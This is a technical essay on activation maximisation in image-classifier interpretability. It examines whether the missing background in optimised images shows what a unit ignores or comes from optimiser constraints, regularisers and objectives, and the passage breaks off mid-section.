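# Why activation maximisation can leave out the background of an image

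## How activation maximisation works and what counts as background

Activation maximisation is a technique for finding out what a part of an image-processing neural network responds to. A researcher picks one part of a trained network, and a program adjusts an image step by step until that part responds as strongly as the search can make it. Researchers use the result, called the optimised image, as evidence of what the part detects. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the technique, which is also called feature visualisation.

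Optimised images often show one pattern, alone or repeated, with little of the scene that surrounds it in photographs. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, says that an image made for the "bell pepper" category may contain several scattered segments of pepper and no whole pepper. Researchers disagree about what to infer from the missing surroundings, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the optimisation does to each pixel.

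### Units in an image classifier

An image classifier takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue, and computes a score for each category it knows through layers of simple arithmetic. In a convolutional network, the older of the two common designs, each layer slides a set of small filters, which are grids of weights, over the output of the previous layer. At every position, the network multiplies the numbers under the filter by those weights, adds up the products and a constant, and in most designs replaces a negative total with zero.

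A filter produces a map of numbers, called a channel, with high values where its pattern occurs and low values elsewhere. The filter's output at one position in the map is a neuron. A unit is any element whose response someone studies, whether a neuron or a whole channel, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given image.

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. In the first layer, this is only the few pixels under the neuron's filter. With filters three pixels wide that move one pixel at a time, the receptive field is a 3×3 square in the first layer, 5×5 in the second and 7×7 in the third. Deep in a network, it may cover the whole image.

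Vision transformers, the newer design, cut the image into patches and let information pass between all of them, so a distant patch can affect a neuron almost from the start. This makes it easy to misidentify the source of a response. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that the patch where a feature's activation peaks often only appears alongside whatever causes the activation. One feature seemed to detect open mouths, but its activation depended on eyes and a nose together. A region drives a unit if altering the region changes the activation, not merely if the region appears in the same photographs.

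Two other kinds of unit are class outputs and learned feature directions. A class output is the network's final score for one category. Its raw value is the logit, and a final operation called softmax turns all the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A learned feature direction is a particular combination of many neurons. Researchers now often find such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations using only a few active components at a time.

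### The algorithm

The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat many images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. The direct equivalent for a network is to run a large photograph collection through it and keep the dataset examples, the photographs that activate the unit most. Nguyen and colleagues point out the trouble with this: if a picture of a bird on a branch activates a unit, the picture does not settle whether the bird or the branch is responsible. Activation maximisation builds an image from nothing instead. Erhan and colleagues stated the problem as

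x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, and h(x) is the unit's activation with the network's weights held fixed. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and it must equal a chosen number ρ. The solution x* is the image with the highest activation among all images of that norm. Without this constraint, a search could keep increasing the activation of many units by raising the contrast indefinitely.

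No formula gives x* for a unit deep in a network, so a program climbs towards it:

1. Start from an image without content, either random noise or flat grey.
2. Run the image through the network and record the unit's activation.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the activation would change if that pixel's value rose slightly.
4. Move all the pixels a small step along the gradient, x ← x + ε ∂h/∂x, where ε sets the size of the step.
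5. Apply the constraint, for example by rescaling the image to the permitted norm.
6. Repeat until the activation hardly rises any more, or for a fixed number of steps.

Training a network uses the same gradient machinery, but there the weights change and the images stay as they are.

Erhan and colleagues ran activation maximisation on networks trained on 28×28-pixel handwritten digits and 12×12-pixel patches of natural images. After every step, they rescaled the image to the average norm of the training examples. They tried nine random starts per unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. With 20×20-pixel patches, this was no longer the case. They noticed that the results looked more like parts of images than whole examples, and suggested that this might represent a single unit more accurately.

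For a first-layer unit, the effect of the constraint can be calculated exactly. Before any cut-off at zero, the unit computes h(x) = w·x + b, a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant. The image of norm ρ that maximises h is x* = ρw/‖w‖, a scaled copy of the filter w. A pixel with zero weight therefore gets the value zero, and a pixel with a hundredth of the largest weight gets a hundredth of the largest value, which looks much the same as zero on a screen.

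Later work mostly replaced the fixed norm with a penalty. Nguyen and colleagues write the general form as

x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)]

where a(x) is the activation and R(x) is a cost that grows as the image becomes less acceptable. An early instance comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who maximised a class score minus λ‖x‖², with λ setting the price of contrast. They began from an image of zeros, which for their network stood for the average training photograph, and added that average back at the end. A pixel that the search never moved therefore finished with the average colour, close to a neutral grey.

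Limiting contrast is not enough to produce legible pictures, because the search tends to find fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing to a person. Regularisers suppress most of that noise. They are penalties or operations that keep the image smooth, low in contrast or stable under small shifts. Some are never written as a formula R(x), because the program blurs or shifts the image directly at each step. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used 2,560 steps for most of its pictures. At each step, the program pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again. It also stores the image as a sum of waves instead of pixels, which makes fine noise build up more slowly.

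A learned prior is a stronger constraint that uses a generative model trained on real images to keep the optimised image realistic. Attribution instead takes an existing image and scores how much each region contributed to a unit's activation.

### What the search maximises

The formulas do not specify which number counts as the activation. Olah and colleagues describe several choices, three of which recur throughout the debate over backgrounds.

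- **The neuron objective** takes one neuron, at one position in one channel. Pixels outside its receptive field have a gradient of exactly zero. They stay blank because no connection reaches them, whatever the unit detects.
- **The channel objective** takes all positions of one channel together, as a sum or an average. It tends to fill the picture with copies of one pattern, since, as *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains, every pixel lies near the centre of some neuron's receptive field.
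- **The class-output objective** takes the score for one category, normally the logit. It rewards any visible evidence for the category, including several copies of the same evidence.

Most researchers avoid using the softmax probability as a target. Simonyan and colleagues argued that a search can raise one category's probability by lowering the scores of the others, and they got poor images when they tried it. Olah and colleagues also got better images from logits but were less sure why. Softmax may just be harder to optimise through.

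These methods are still in use. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied the same procedure to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. A transformer has no convolutional channels, so they picked one coordinate of the vector that the network keeps for each patch and combined its values over all patches. For MobileNet, the smallest convolutional network, the procedure produced clusters of repeated ladybirds or butterflies. For the transformer, it produced diffuse images without clear boundaries, in which it is harder to separate a pattern from the rest of the image. The images were compared by eye, so the comparison shows only a difference in appearance.

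Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, used activation maximisation on sparse-autoencoder features of a convolutional network trained to recognise ten categories. His objective subtracts one penalty for large pixel values and another for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. For a feature associated with golf balls, the image went from noise through vague circles to recognisable dimpled balls. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, used the method to check what sparse-autoencoder features respond to in microscope images of human neurons. They report clusters of mitochondria and lysosomes around the nucleus.

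### Two meanings of background

In a photograph, the background is the scene behind or around an object, such as the lawn under a dog. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) use the word this way in *VITAL* when they warn that a unit for an animal's facial features may be correlated with grass, because animals in training photographs often stand on it.

In an optimised image, the background is whatever area lies outside the drawn pattern. Its appearance depends on the optimisation procedure, not on a photographed scene. The area is grey if the search started from grey and did not change it, and may still be noise if the search started from noise. Görgün and colleagues observe such noise in the irrelevant areas of their images, although they make these by matching the statistics of real images instead of maximising an activation. "Blank area" is a safer name than "background", provided that "blank"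 means "without a recognisable pattern" and not "empty".

An image can leave out the background without having any blank area. A channel image tiled from edge to edge with beaks, for example, contains no sky or branches. An image of one dog's face on a grey field does have a large blank area, and the question is whether a lawn there would have changed the unit's activation.

Both meanings also depend on what someone has already decided the unit detects. If a unit responds to both dogs and lawns, the lawn is background only because somebody labelled the unit "dog"; if they had labelled it "grass", the dog would be the background.

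### Four readings of a blank area

Suppose a unit responds to dog faces, dogs in the training photographs usually stand on grass, and the optimised image shows a face surrounded by grey. At least four facts about the unit could explain this image. For each, the table gives the change in activation when grass replaces the grey, with and without the face.

| Reading | Grass added, face present | Grass added, face absent |
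|---|---|---|
| The unit is indifferent to the area | No change | No change |
| The area drives the unit weakly | Small rise | Small rise |
| The area is redundant once the pattern is there | Little or no change | Clear rise |
| The usual content suppresses the unit | Fall | Fall, or no change if the activation is already at its floor |

People disagree about which row explains a missing background. Some take the blank area as a sign that the background does not affect the unit. Critics reply that any of the other three rows could explain the same grey area, and that in those cases the picture leaves out something that does affect the unit.

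In an optimised image, areas that a neuron ignores can look the same as areas that affect it weakly. In the first-layer example above, no viewer could tell pixels with a small weight from pixels with zero weight. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* notes more generally that an ordinary optimised image cannot distinguish the areas that strongly influence a neuron from those that do so only marginally. The article therefore lets parts of the image become transparent. At each step a new random backdrop shows through the transparent parts, and the search maximises the activation multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the image gets more opaque. Transparency is then supposed to mean that the area could hold anything. But a region that contributes a little will also turn transparent if keeping it opaque raises the activation too little to offset the drop in that factor, so the method separates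 strong influence from the rest but still does not separate weak influence from none.

Redundancy is easiest to see in a unit that outputs the larger of two signals. If a dog's face supplies a signal of 10 and grass a signal of 4, an image containing the face gives an output of 10 with or without grass. A maximum passes its gradient only to the larger input, so the gradient for the grass pixels is exactly zero and does not lead the search to add grass. Without the face, grass raises the output from 0 to 4, so grass would activate the unit in a photograph where something hides the dog's face.

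Image content can also suppress a neuron. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. A network can build such a neuron from a negative weight on a detector of the unwanted concept, plus some other source of positive signal. Their first example is an output for Irish setters that falls when another breed's snout is visible. Maximisation produces images without the suppressing content, so the viewer never learns what it was. Hesse and colleagues propose also searching for the image that lowers the unit's activation most. In the dog-face unit, suppression would mean that a detector in a lower layer responds to grass and reduces the unit's activation. Once that detector's output has dropped to zero, further changes to the background don't raise the unit's activation,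 and the background can stay grey.

A reading therefore applies only to one unit, one area and one kind of content. In the same grey area, snow might suppress a unit for which grass is merely redundant, and another unit in the same layer might respond to neither.

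## The view that a missing background shows what the unit ignores

The simplest explanation of a blank area is that the unit ignores whatever usually fills it. On this view, if the optimised image for a dog-face unit contains no lawn, then lawns do not affect the unit, however often they surround dogs in the training photographs. The view goes back to *Feature Visualization*, by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. The paper argues that building images from scratch is useful even when a photograph collection already contains strong examples, because optimisation separates what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies the cause.

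Zhu and Cangelosi repeated the argument almost word for word in 2025, and *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), a study of how reliable optimised images are, quotes it in a list of what researchers expect from such images.

### Causes and correlates

Photographs can mislead because some objects often appear together in them. Suppose a unit outputs 10 whenever a bird is visible and 0 otherwise. In a collection of 200 photographs, 100 show a branch, and 90 of those also show a bird. Of the other 100, only 10 show a bird. The unit's average activation is then 9 for photographs with a branch and 1 for the rest, and 90 of the 100 photographs that activate it contain a branch. Someone looking through those 100 would have good reason to suspect that the unit detects branches.

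Activation maximisation avoids this problem because it follows the gradient instead of choosing among photographs. If the activation does not depend on the pixels in some region, the gradient for those pixels is zero in every image, so they keep their starting colour. The resulting image therefore shows a bird and no branch, which is correct for this unit.

*Feature Visualization* illustrates the argument with four units from a middle layer of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. For each unit, it shows dataset examples beside an optimised image, with a caption question about which of two things the unit detects.

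| Unit in layer mixed4a | What the photographs suggest | What the optimised image suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Baseballs | Stripes |
| 240 | Animal faces | Snouts |
| 453 | Clouds | Fluffiness |
| 492 | Buildings | Sky |

Not all of these pairs concern background. The snout pair is closest to the missing lawn, because the rest of the face appears with the snout in photographs. A viewer who saw only photographs would think the whole face was the cause. Stripes and fluffiness are properties that a baseball or a cloud shares with many other things, not regions of an image, so those two pairs separate a texture from the object that usually has it.

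The sky pair is probably the most useful one for this view, because the optimised image suggests that the unit responds to the sky, which most people would call the background, rather than to the building. If activation maximisation simply left out backgrounds, it should have left out the sky.

However, the evidence for all four pairs consists of pictures. The article reports no trial in which someone erased the building from a photograph and measured the effect on unit 492. The article also mostly uses the channel objective, so the rest of the animal may be missing only because more snouts took up the space.

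Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, describe a testable promise that an optimised image should help a viewer tell whether a unit responds to an eye alone or to a dog's whole face. When they tested people on a related task, optimised images gave no substantial advantage over photographs.

### The case of the curve detectors

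In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the strongest version of the causal claim. They wrote that an optimised image establishes a causal link, because the search added everything in it to make the neuron fire more. Their main example is a family of curve detectors in an early layer of GoogLeNet, each of which responds to curved lines at a particular orientation.

A follow-up article, *Curve Detectors*, examines one of these units, 3b:379, in detail. Many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks, which could suggest a clock detector, but the optimised images show curves, even when the search is pushed to produce varied results. *Curve Detectors* also tests the unit on plain computer-drawn curves with no clock or scene around them. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average over the photograph collection,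 so a curve detector evidently doesn't need a clock or any other surroundings to respond strongly.

The connections between layers support the same conclusion. *Zoom In* traced the weights that feed the curve detectors and found in them a method for detecting curves. It found no sign of a second cause of firing, although the role of many smaller weights remained unclear.

The optimised images for these units also contain more than the label "curve" would suggest. The two sides of the curve have bright, contrasting colours, and short lines stick out from its edge at right angles. According to *Curve Detectors*, the units only weakly prefer these lines. This gives some support to the view that a blank area shows what a unit ignores, since even a weakly preferred feature appeared in the images. But the lines sit directly on the curve, and a weak preference for something farther from the main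 pattern, such as a lawn some distance from a dog's face, might not show up so readily.

### Two omissions that a second test confirmed

A more direct check would take something missing from an optimised image, predict that the network ignores it, and test that prediction on real inputs. Nguyen and colleagues describe two such cases, but both concern a system's final output rather than a unit inside it.

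In one case, the researchers looked for images that would make an image-captioning network produce "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images showed trees and branches but no birds. The researchers then took a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network had captioned correctly, and erased the bird by hand. The caption still mentioned a bird. The optimised images lacked a bird because the branch, which most people would call background, was enough to produce the caption.

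This omission is informative because the search could draw birds. It used a generator trained on ImageNet photographs as a learned prior, and the same method produced birds when the target was a bird category. Nguyen and colleagues could not say whether the error came from the captioner's image component or its language component.

The other case is a network that names the activity in a video. The optimised videos looked like frames of an activity, such as a basketball game, with no continuity between them. This suggested that the network ignored the order of the frames. When the researchers shuffled the frames of real videos, the network's first-choice labels stayed similar.

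These two cases don't give a success rate. The survey presents both as applications of activation maximisation, and such a list is less likely to include an omission that misled someone. In both cases the optimised image led to a good guess, but only the second test, with the erased bird or the shuffled frames, established that the guess was right.

### Why realism can bring the correlations back

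If photographs contain misleading correlations that unconstrained optimisation avoids, making optimised images more like photographs may reintroduce those correlations. *Feature Visualization* describes this as a scale of regularisation.

Without regularisation, noise dominates the image. Progressively stronger methods use penalties on fine detail, then random shifts, rotations and changes of size, then learned priors. The strongest replaces optimisation with a search through the photograph collection. "Feature Visualization" claims that weak regularisation avoids misleading correlations but is less connected to how the network behaves in real use, while strong regularisation gives more realistic images at the risk of misleading correlations.

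A formula from Nguyen and colleagues makes the risk easier to see. Leaving out a term for random noise, they write one step of a search with a prior as

x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(x)/∂x

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the network assigns to category y, and p(x) is the probability of the image under a model of real photographs. ε₁ and ε₂ set how strongly each influences the search. If the network ignores lawns, the gradient from p(y|x) is zero at a pixel beside a dog's face. The gradient from p(x) need not be zero there, because a dog on grass may be a more typical photograph than a dog on a grey field. The search can therefore add a lawn that the network ignores. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert point out that, in the extreme case, maximising the prior p(x) and the category's probability together gives a generator of typical pictures of that category.

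On this view, a grey field around a dog's face counts in the image's favour, because it suggests that no model of what photographs usually contain has filled in the scene. A lawn in a photorealistic optimised image could come either from what the unit responds to or from such a model.

I would be too quick, though, to treat weak regularisation as neutral about backgrounds.

 

*Feature Visualization* acknowledges that penalties on fine detail also suppress legitimate edges. A lawn is mostly fine detail, so such a penalty could keep grass out of the image even if the unit responds to grass, but removing the penalty brings the noise back. The images least influenced by photographic correlations are also the hardest to read, and most published images, including those in the article, are moderately influenced by them.

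### Areas that could contain anything

Grey is also a colour, and the network processes it like any other. A viewer cannot tell whether a unit is indifferent to a grey area or responds best when the area is grey. Mordvintsev and colleagues addressed this ambiguity in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* by letting the search leave parts of an image transparent. Each pixel gets an opacity α between 0 and 1 in addition to its colour, and the network receives the blend

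O = αI + (1 − α)B

where I is the painted colour, B is the colour of a background behind the image, and O is the colour that enters the network. At α = 1 the background is invisible, and at α = 0 only the background shows. At α = 0.25, a quarter of the blend comes from the paint and the rest from the background.

The choice of background B determines what transparency means. If B were always black, the search could leave a pixel transparent because black happened to suit the unit there. The paper notes that this would amount to making an ordinary optimised image and then declaring its black parts transparent. B therefore changes at random from step to step. If the unit's activation depends on sky in some area, a random background will usually fail to provide it, so the search can guarantee the sky only by painting it. If the area doesn't affect the activation, the search can leave it transparent.

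Random backgrounds alone do not produce transparency. An opaque image gives the search full control over what the network receives, so by default the whole image becomes opaque. To prevent this, the authors changed the objective to

F = h · (1 − m)

where h is the original objective, such as the unit's activation, and m is the average opacity of the image. An image with an activation of 20 and an average opacity of 0.9 scores 2. One with an activation of only 12 and an average opacity of 0.2 scores 9.6, so the search prefers it.

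The balance between the two aims shifts as the image changes. By the product rule, a small step changes F by (1 − m)Δh − hΔm. When the image is almost opaque, 1 − m is close to zero, so a gain in activation adds little to F and the search mainly reduces opacity. Almost all of the gain is added to F when the image is mostly transparent.

Three of the article's four authors had written *Feature Visualization* the year before. They now admitted that an ordinary optimised image of a single neuron does not separate strong from marginal influence, which limits the earlier argument. Such an image might still separate causes from correlates, but it does not rank the causes, which they tried to do by using transparency.

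They also tried real images and several types of noise as backgrounds, and found no meaningful difference as long as the backgrounds were random enough. For simplicity, they settled on smooth random noise. The comparison makes it less likely that the transparent areas are an accident of one particular background, but it is weaker evidence about content that the backgrounds rarely include. If a lawn suppresses a unit, for example, smooth noise will seldom look enough like a lawn to reveal this, so the area can stay transparent.

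### What the view has to assume

The arguments so far support two inferences. If a unit ignores a region, the gradient there is zero and does not lead the search to draw anything. If the search did draw something, drawing it helped to raise the activation, regularisers aside, as *Zoom In* claims. Neither inference shows that a unit ignores an area left blank. That conclusion requires a third claim, that the search will draw any region that drives the unit.

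The researchers who made the causal argument checked this third statement. *Zoom In* uses optimised images to establish the causal link, then uses dataset examples to test whether the unit also reacts to a second kind of stimulus. It gives seven lines of evidence for the curve detectors but does not fully exclude a rare second cause. *Curve Detectors* also questions whether the image that activates a neuron most is representative of the neuron's behaviour, since the neuron might respond weakly to something quite different.

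The search may not have finished when the program stops. *Feature Visualization* reports that the activation seems to keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so the search has slowed down without reaching a maximum. A region with a small gradient may therefore be blank because the program stopped before drawing it, rather than because the unit ignores it.

The same article contains a small counterexample to the assumption. The ordinary optimised image for unit 143 in layer mixed4a shows two eyes and edges that curve downwards, which suggests the top of a dog's head. The authors then produced several images at once and added a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. For each image, the term uses a table with the entries

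G_ij = Σ a_i(x, y) · a_j(x, y)

where a_i(x, y) is the activation of channel i at position (x, y) and the sum runs over all positions. The table records which channels are active together, regardless of where in the image this happens, and the search pays a cost when two images have similar tables.

Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. These images suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. The dataset examples broadly agreed, and one was a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. The first image had therefore included eyes, which were not needed to activate the unit, and left out upward curves, which could also appear in a strongly activating image. However, the extra term's pressure to make images differ can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. If a lawn appeared in one of these images, someone would still have to check that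 the unit responds to it.

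## The view that the optimiser leaves out regions that drive the unit

On this view, the optimiser often leaves out regions that drive the unit, so a blank area may not show what the unit ignores. The optimiser works within limits on contrast, smoothness or space. A background that contributes heavily to the unit's activation in photographs may raise it less than other content would within those limits. The optimiser then draws the other content and leaves the background faint or blank.

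The case for this view rests partly on arithmetic and partly on what the designers of these methods wrote about their choices. All the arithmetic uses invented units with round numbers, so it can show that an omission is possible but not how often it happens in real networks.

### Many pixels with small weights

A hypothetical unit outputs a weighted sum of 1,000 pixels. An object covers 100 of the pixels, each with a weight of 3, and the background covers the other 900, each with a weight of 0.5. A pixel's contrast is its distance from grey in the direction that raises the activation.

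A photograph that matches both patterns at contrast 1 gets an activation of 100 × 3 = 300 from the object and 900 × 0.5 = 450 from the background. Painting the background grey would therefore remove 60 per cent of the total activation of 750.

Now let a search choose the image, but hold the sum of the squared contrasts at 1,000, which is also the photograph's total. The best image is a scaled copy of the weights:

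x = w · √(1000 / (100 × 3² + 900 × 0.5²)) = 0.943 w

Object pixels get a contrast of 2.83 and background pixels 0.47, so a viewer sees a vivid object on a background with a sixth of its contrast. The activation rises to about 1,061, of which the background supplies 20 per cent. A pixel's weight now determines both how much contrast the pixel gets and how much each unit of that contrast adds to the activation.

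Other limits give other pictures of the same illustrative unit.

| Image | Object contrast | Background contrast | Background's share of the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching photograph | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Optimum with squared contrast totalling 1,000 | 2.83 | 0.47 | 20% |
| Optimum with a cap of 1 per pixel | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Optimum with the same cap and a penalty of 1 per unit of contrast | 1 | 0 | 0% |

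With only the cap, the optimiser sets every pixel to its maximum and the background appears in full. With the penalty added, raising the background contrast by 1 increases the unit's activation by 0.5 but adds 1 to the penalty, so the optimiser leaves the background grey. The unit is the same in every row, so whether its background appears depends on the researcher's choice of constraint.

The background's contrast also depends on the form of the penalty. If the penalty on a contrast of x is proportional to xᵖ, with p above 1, the best contrast is proportional to w^(1/(p−1)). The squared penalty of Simonyan and colleagues (p = 2) gives the background in the example a sixth of the object's contrast. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, used p = 6, which would give the background 70 per cent of the object's contrast if nothing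 else limited the image. They combined this penalty with a hard cap at twice a pixel's typical contrast. They found that pixels tended to saturate with the cap alone, much as in the third row of the table.

Units deep in a network are not weighted sums of pixels, so these ratios do not apply to them. But Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) report in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* that weak contributions from all over the image do occur in real networks. They write that even when some pixels already show the main object, the gradient for the other pixels is generally not zero, and those pixels shift to show some pattern that raises the activation slightly.

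They also tentatively suggest why a gradient can understate a common kind of content. In the first layer of their network design, the five edge filters for the broadest patterns had an average activation of 90 on ordinary photographs, against 5.4 for the five filters for the finest patterns. A unit in the next layer that uses both would need much larger weights on the fine filters. If, for example, the weights were 17 on the fine filters and 1 on the broad ones, both kinds would contribute about 90 in a typical photograph, but an equal small change in a fine filter's activation would move the unit 17 times as much. A search that follows the gradient will therefore produce too much fine detail.

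Yosinski and colleagues suggest that rare features in higher layers may be overdrawn in the same way. If so, a smooth sky or a plain wall could contribute a great deal to the unit's activation in photographs, yet the search could do little to produce it. They say the hypothesis needs more study.

### Transparency can hide a large contribution

The transparency objective of *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, which multiplies the activation by one minus the average opacity, should separate regions that matter from regions that don't. For the illustrative unit under the cap of 1, it fails to do so. Suppose the object is opaque, the search paints a fraction t of the background, and the random backdrops behind the rest cancel out on average. The search then maximises

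F(t) = (300 + 450t)(0.9 − 0.9t)

F is 270 with no background and 0 with all of the background, and it peaks at about 281 when t = 1/6. The optimiser therefore makes five sixths of the background transparent, although that part supplied half of the activation in the photograph.

If the background's weight were 0.3 instead of 0.5, it would still supply 270 of 570 in the photograph, or 47 per cent, but it would disappear completely from the optimised image because painting any of it lowers F. For a unit of this form, the whole background turns transparent unless it contributes more in total than the object does. That is a high threshold for a region that covers most of the image, and a transparent area in a real optimised image could have fallen short of it by a little or by a lot.

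### Why the same fragment appears many times

A search has to allocate contrast, and when the objective averages a channel over all positions, it also has to allocate space among different kinds of content.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a channel scores 3 on patches of the object and 1 on patches of background. In a photograph where the object fills a tenth of the frame, the object adds 0.3 to the average and the background adds 0.9, so the background supplies three quarters of the activation. But the optimiser can change every patch, and object patches always score higher. The best image is therefore filled with the object, with an average of 3 and no background. It would still have no background if background patches scored 2.9.

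The same argument applies to backgrounds. If patches of background scored 4, they would fill the image and the object would disappear. *Feature Visualization* shows an image of sky for unit 492. The buildings may also drive the unit and be missing only because they scored less per patch than the sky.

A class output doesn't explicitly average over positions, but images optimised for it also fill up with copies. In *Saliency-driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Tamboli and colleagues (2020) followed one search for the category "Madagascar cat". The image showed two cats after 100 steps, three after 200 and four after 500. They point out that a search can raise a class score by making existing features more convincing or by covering more pixels with them, and this one did both.

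In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) explain that each step of a search for "ostrich" may intensify the ostriches already in the image and also start new fragments, such as extra heads. These changes are hard to separate because a single gradient contains both. In their later survey, they add that changing pixels one by one makes it hard to keep a whole image coherent, while adding another local fragment is easy. They leave open whether the network has learned the whole object or only the fragments.

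The extra copies take up space where a scene could have appeared. However, the class images that Addepalli and colleagues started from contained background features as well as objects. The method that produced these images maximised the logit and kept the image stable under random rotations, crops and changes of scale and colour. The reasoning in *Zoom In* implies that the background features appeared because they raised the logit.

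Addepalli and colleagues treated background features as a defect and designed their own method to suppress them, because such features may be common to many categories and so do not distinguish one from another. Suppressing them is sensible if the aim is to show what sets a category apart. But a feature can raise an output without being specific to it. Suppose grass raised the outputs for "sheep" and "cow" by 4 each. It would not help the network choose between those two, but it would favour both over "ship". An image meant to show what drives the "sheep" output should therefore include the grass.

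### Units that combine two cues

Adding up weighted evidence is only one way to combine an object with its surroundings. Other combinations lead to different images.

If a unit outputs the larger of two signals, the search produces one cue and leaves out the other, as in the earlier example where a face can give a signal of 10 and grass a signal of 4. Which cue appears can depend on the starting image. Suppose the search starts from random noise that gives a grass signal of 0.3 and a face signal of 0.2. The gradient then depends only on the grass signal, so a simple search may raise that signal to 4 and stop with a lawn and no face. Random shifts and larger steps may move the search to the face, but they don't guarantee it.

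A unit that outputs the smaller of two signals needs both of them. Raising one helps only until it passes the other, so the optimiser has to raise each in turn, and the image ends up containing what drives both. The causal argument therefore holds for this kind of unit. If an image activates a unit well but has a blank background, that is fairly strong evidence that the unit does not strictly require a background.

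At the contrast of ordinary photographs, though, a unit may need the background to respond, even if a higher-contrast object could activate it alone. This would happen if the unit with 1,000 pixels also subtracted a constant of 400 and replaced any negative result with zero. In the illustrative photograph, the object alone gives 300 − 400, so the output is 0, but with the background it is 350. In the optimised image with a squared contrast of 1,000, the output is about 660, and it would still be about 450 without the faint background. The background looks dispensable there because the search has raised the object's contrast to nearly three times its value in the photograph.

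The optimiser also removes background that suppresses the unit. If a face adds 10 to the unit's activation and grass subtracts 4, a photograph of a face on grass gives an activation of 6, while the optimised image leaves out the grass and gives 10.

### What the regularisers do to the surroundings

Besides suppressing noise, most regularisers affect what appears around the main pattern. Yosinski and colleagues apply theirs as an operation r after each step along the gradient:

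x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

where a is the activation and η the step size.

**Contrast decay** multiplies every pixel by a number slightly below 1. Yosinski and colleagues use it to stop a few extreme pixels from dominating. In the illustrative unit, a pixel's contrast settles where the gain from each step balances the decay, at a level proportional to the pixel's weight. The background ends up with a sixth of the object's contrast, as it does when the squared contrast is fixed, so decay alone makes a weak background faint but does not erase it.

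Blur weakens fine patterns far more than broad ones. *Feature Visualization* describes it as a squared penalty on each of the waves that make up the image, with a larger penalty for finer waves. Yosinski and colleagues' preferred setting applies a blur of width 1 every four steps. If that width is the standard deviation in pixels, each blur removes about 71 per cent of a wave that repeats every 4 pixels and about 1 per cent of one that repeats every 40. Blur weakens an object's fine detail just as much, but the object's gradient is usually stronger and can restore more of that detail before the next blur. Grass or foliage with a weak gradient is therefore more likely to vanish than a broad patch of sky.

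**Total variation** charges for differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi add up, over the whole image and all colour channels,

[(difference from the pixel to the right)² + (difference from the pixel below)²]^(β/2)

With β = 1, an area of a single colour adds to the penalty only at its edge. A square of 100 by 100 pixels that differs from the surrounding grey by 0.5 adds about 200. If the square instead has stripes two pixels wide that alternate between 0.5 above grey and 0.5 below it, it adds about 5,100. A textured lawn would therefore have to raise the activation far more than a plain wall to offset its penalty. In practice, Mahendran and Vedaldi used β = 2, which removes some spiky artefacts and blurs the image more.

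Addepalli and colleagues write that the total variation penalty ensures that the region around the object fades out, and they regard this as an advantage. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found in 2016 that total variation alone gave images as good as those from total variation combined with random shifts, so a researcher who judges images by legibility has good reason to use it.

Random shifts favour patterns that still activate the unit after the image has moved. Mahendran and Vedaldi write the objective as an average over all permitted shifts and sample a new shift at each step. For a unit that needs stripes at exact positions, averaging can cancel the stripes completely. If the stripes repeat every four pixels and the shifts are 0, 1, 2 and 3 pixels, the updates push each pixel up as often as down. Deep units often tolerate small movements, so this is probably a minor reason for missing backgrounds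 such as lawns.

Shifts can also affect where the optimiser changes the image. In an example from *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, the program optimises an image of 272 by 272 pixels through a randomly placed window of 227 by 227. The window has 46 × 46 = 2,116 possible positions. All of them include the pixels in the middle of the image, but only one includes a given corner pixel. The margins, where photographs usually show background, therefore get fewer updates.

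### Methods that remove the background on purpose

Yosinski and colleagues set some pixels to exactly zero because the pixels around the object kept making small contributions to the activation, and they wanted to "show only the main object". This is the most direct support for the view that optimisers leave out regions that drive the unit, because the researchers knew that the surroundings raised the activation and still removed them.

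One version of this clipping removes the pixels with the lowest contrast. The other removes those with the smallest estimated contribution, which is the size of the pixel's value multiplied by its gradient, summed over the three colours. Measuring the contribution exactly would mean setting each pixel to zero in turn and rerunning the network, which takes 51,529 runs per step for a 227 by 227 pixel image.

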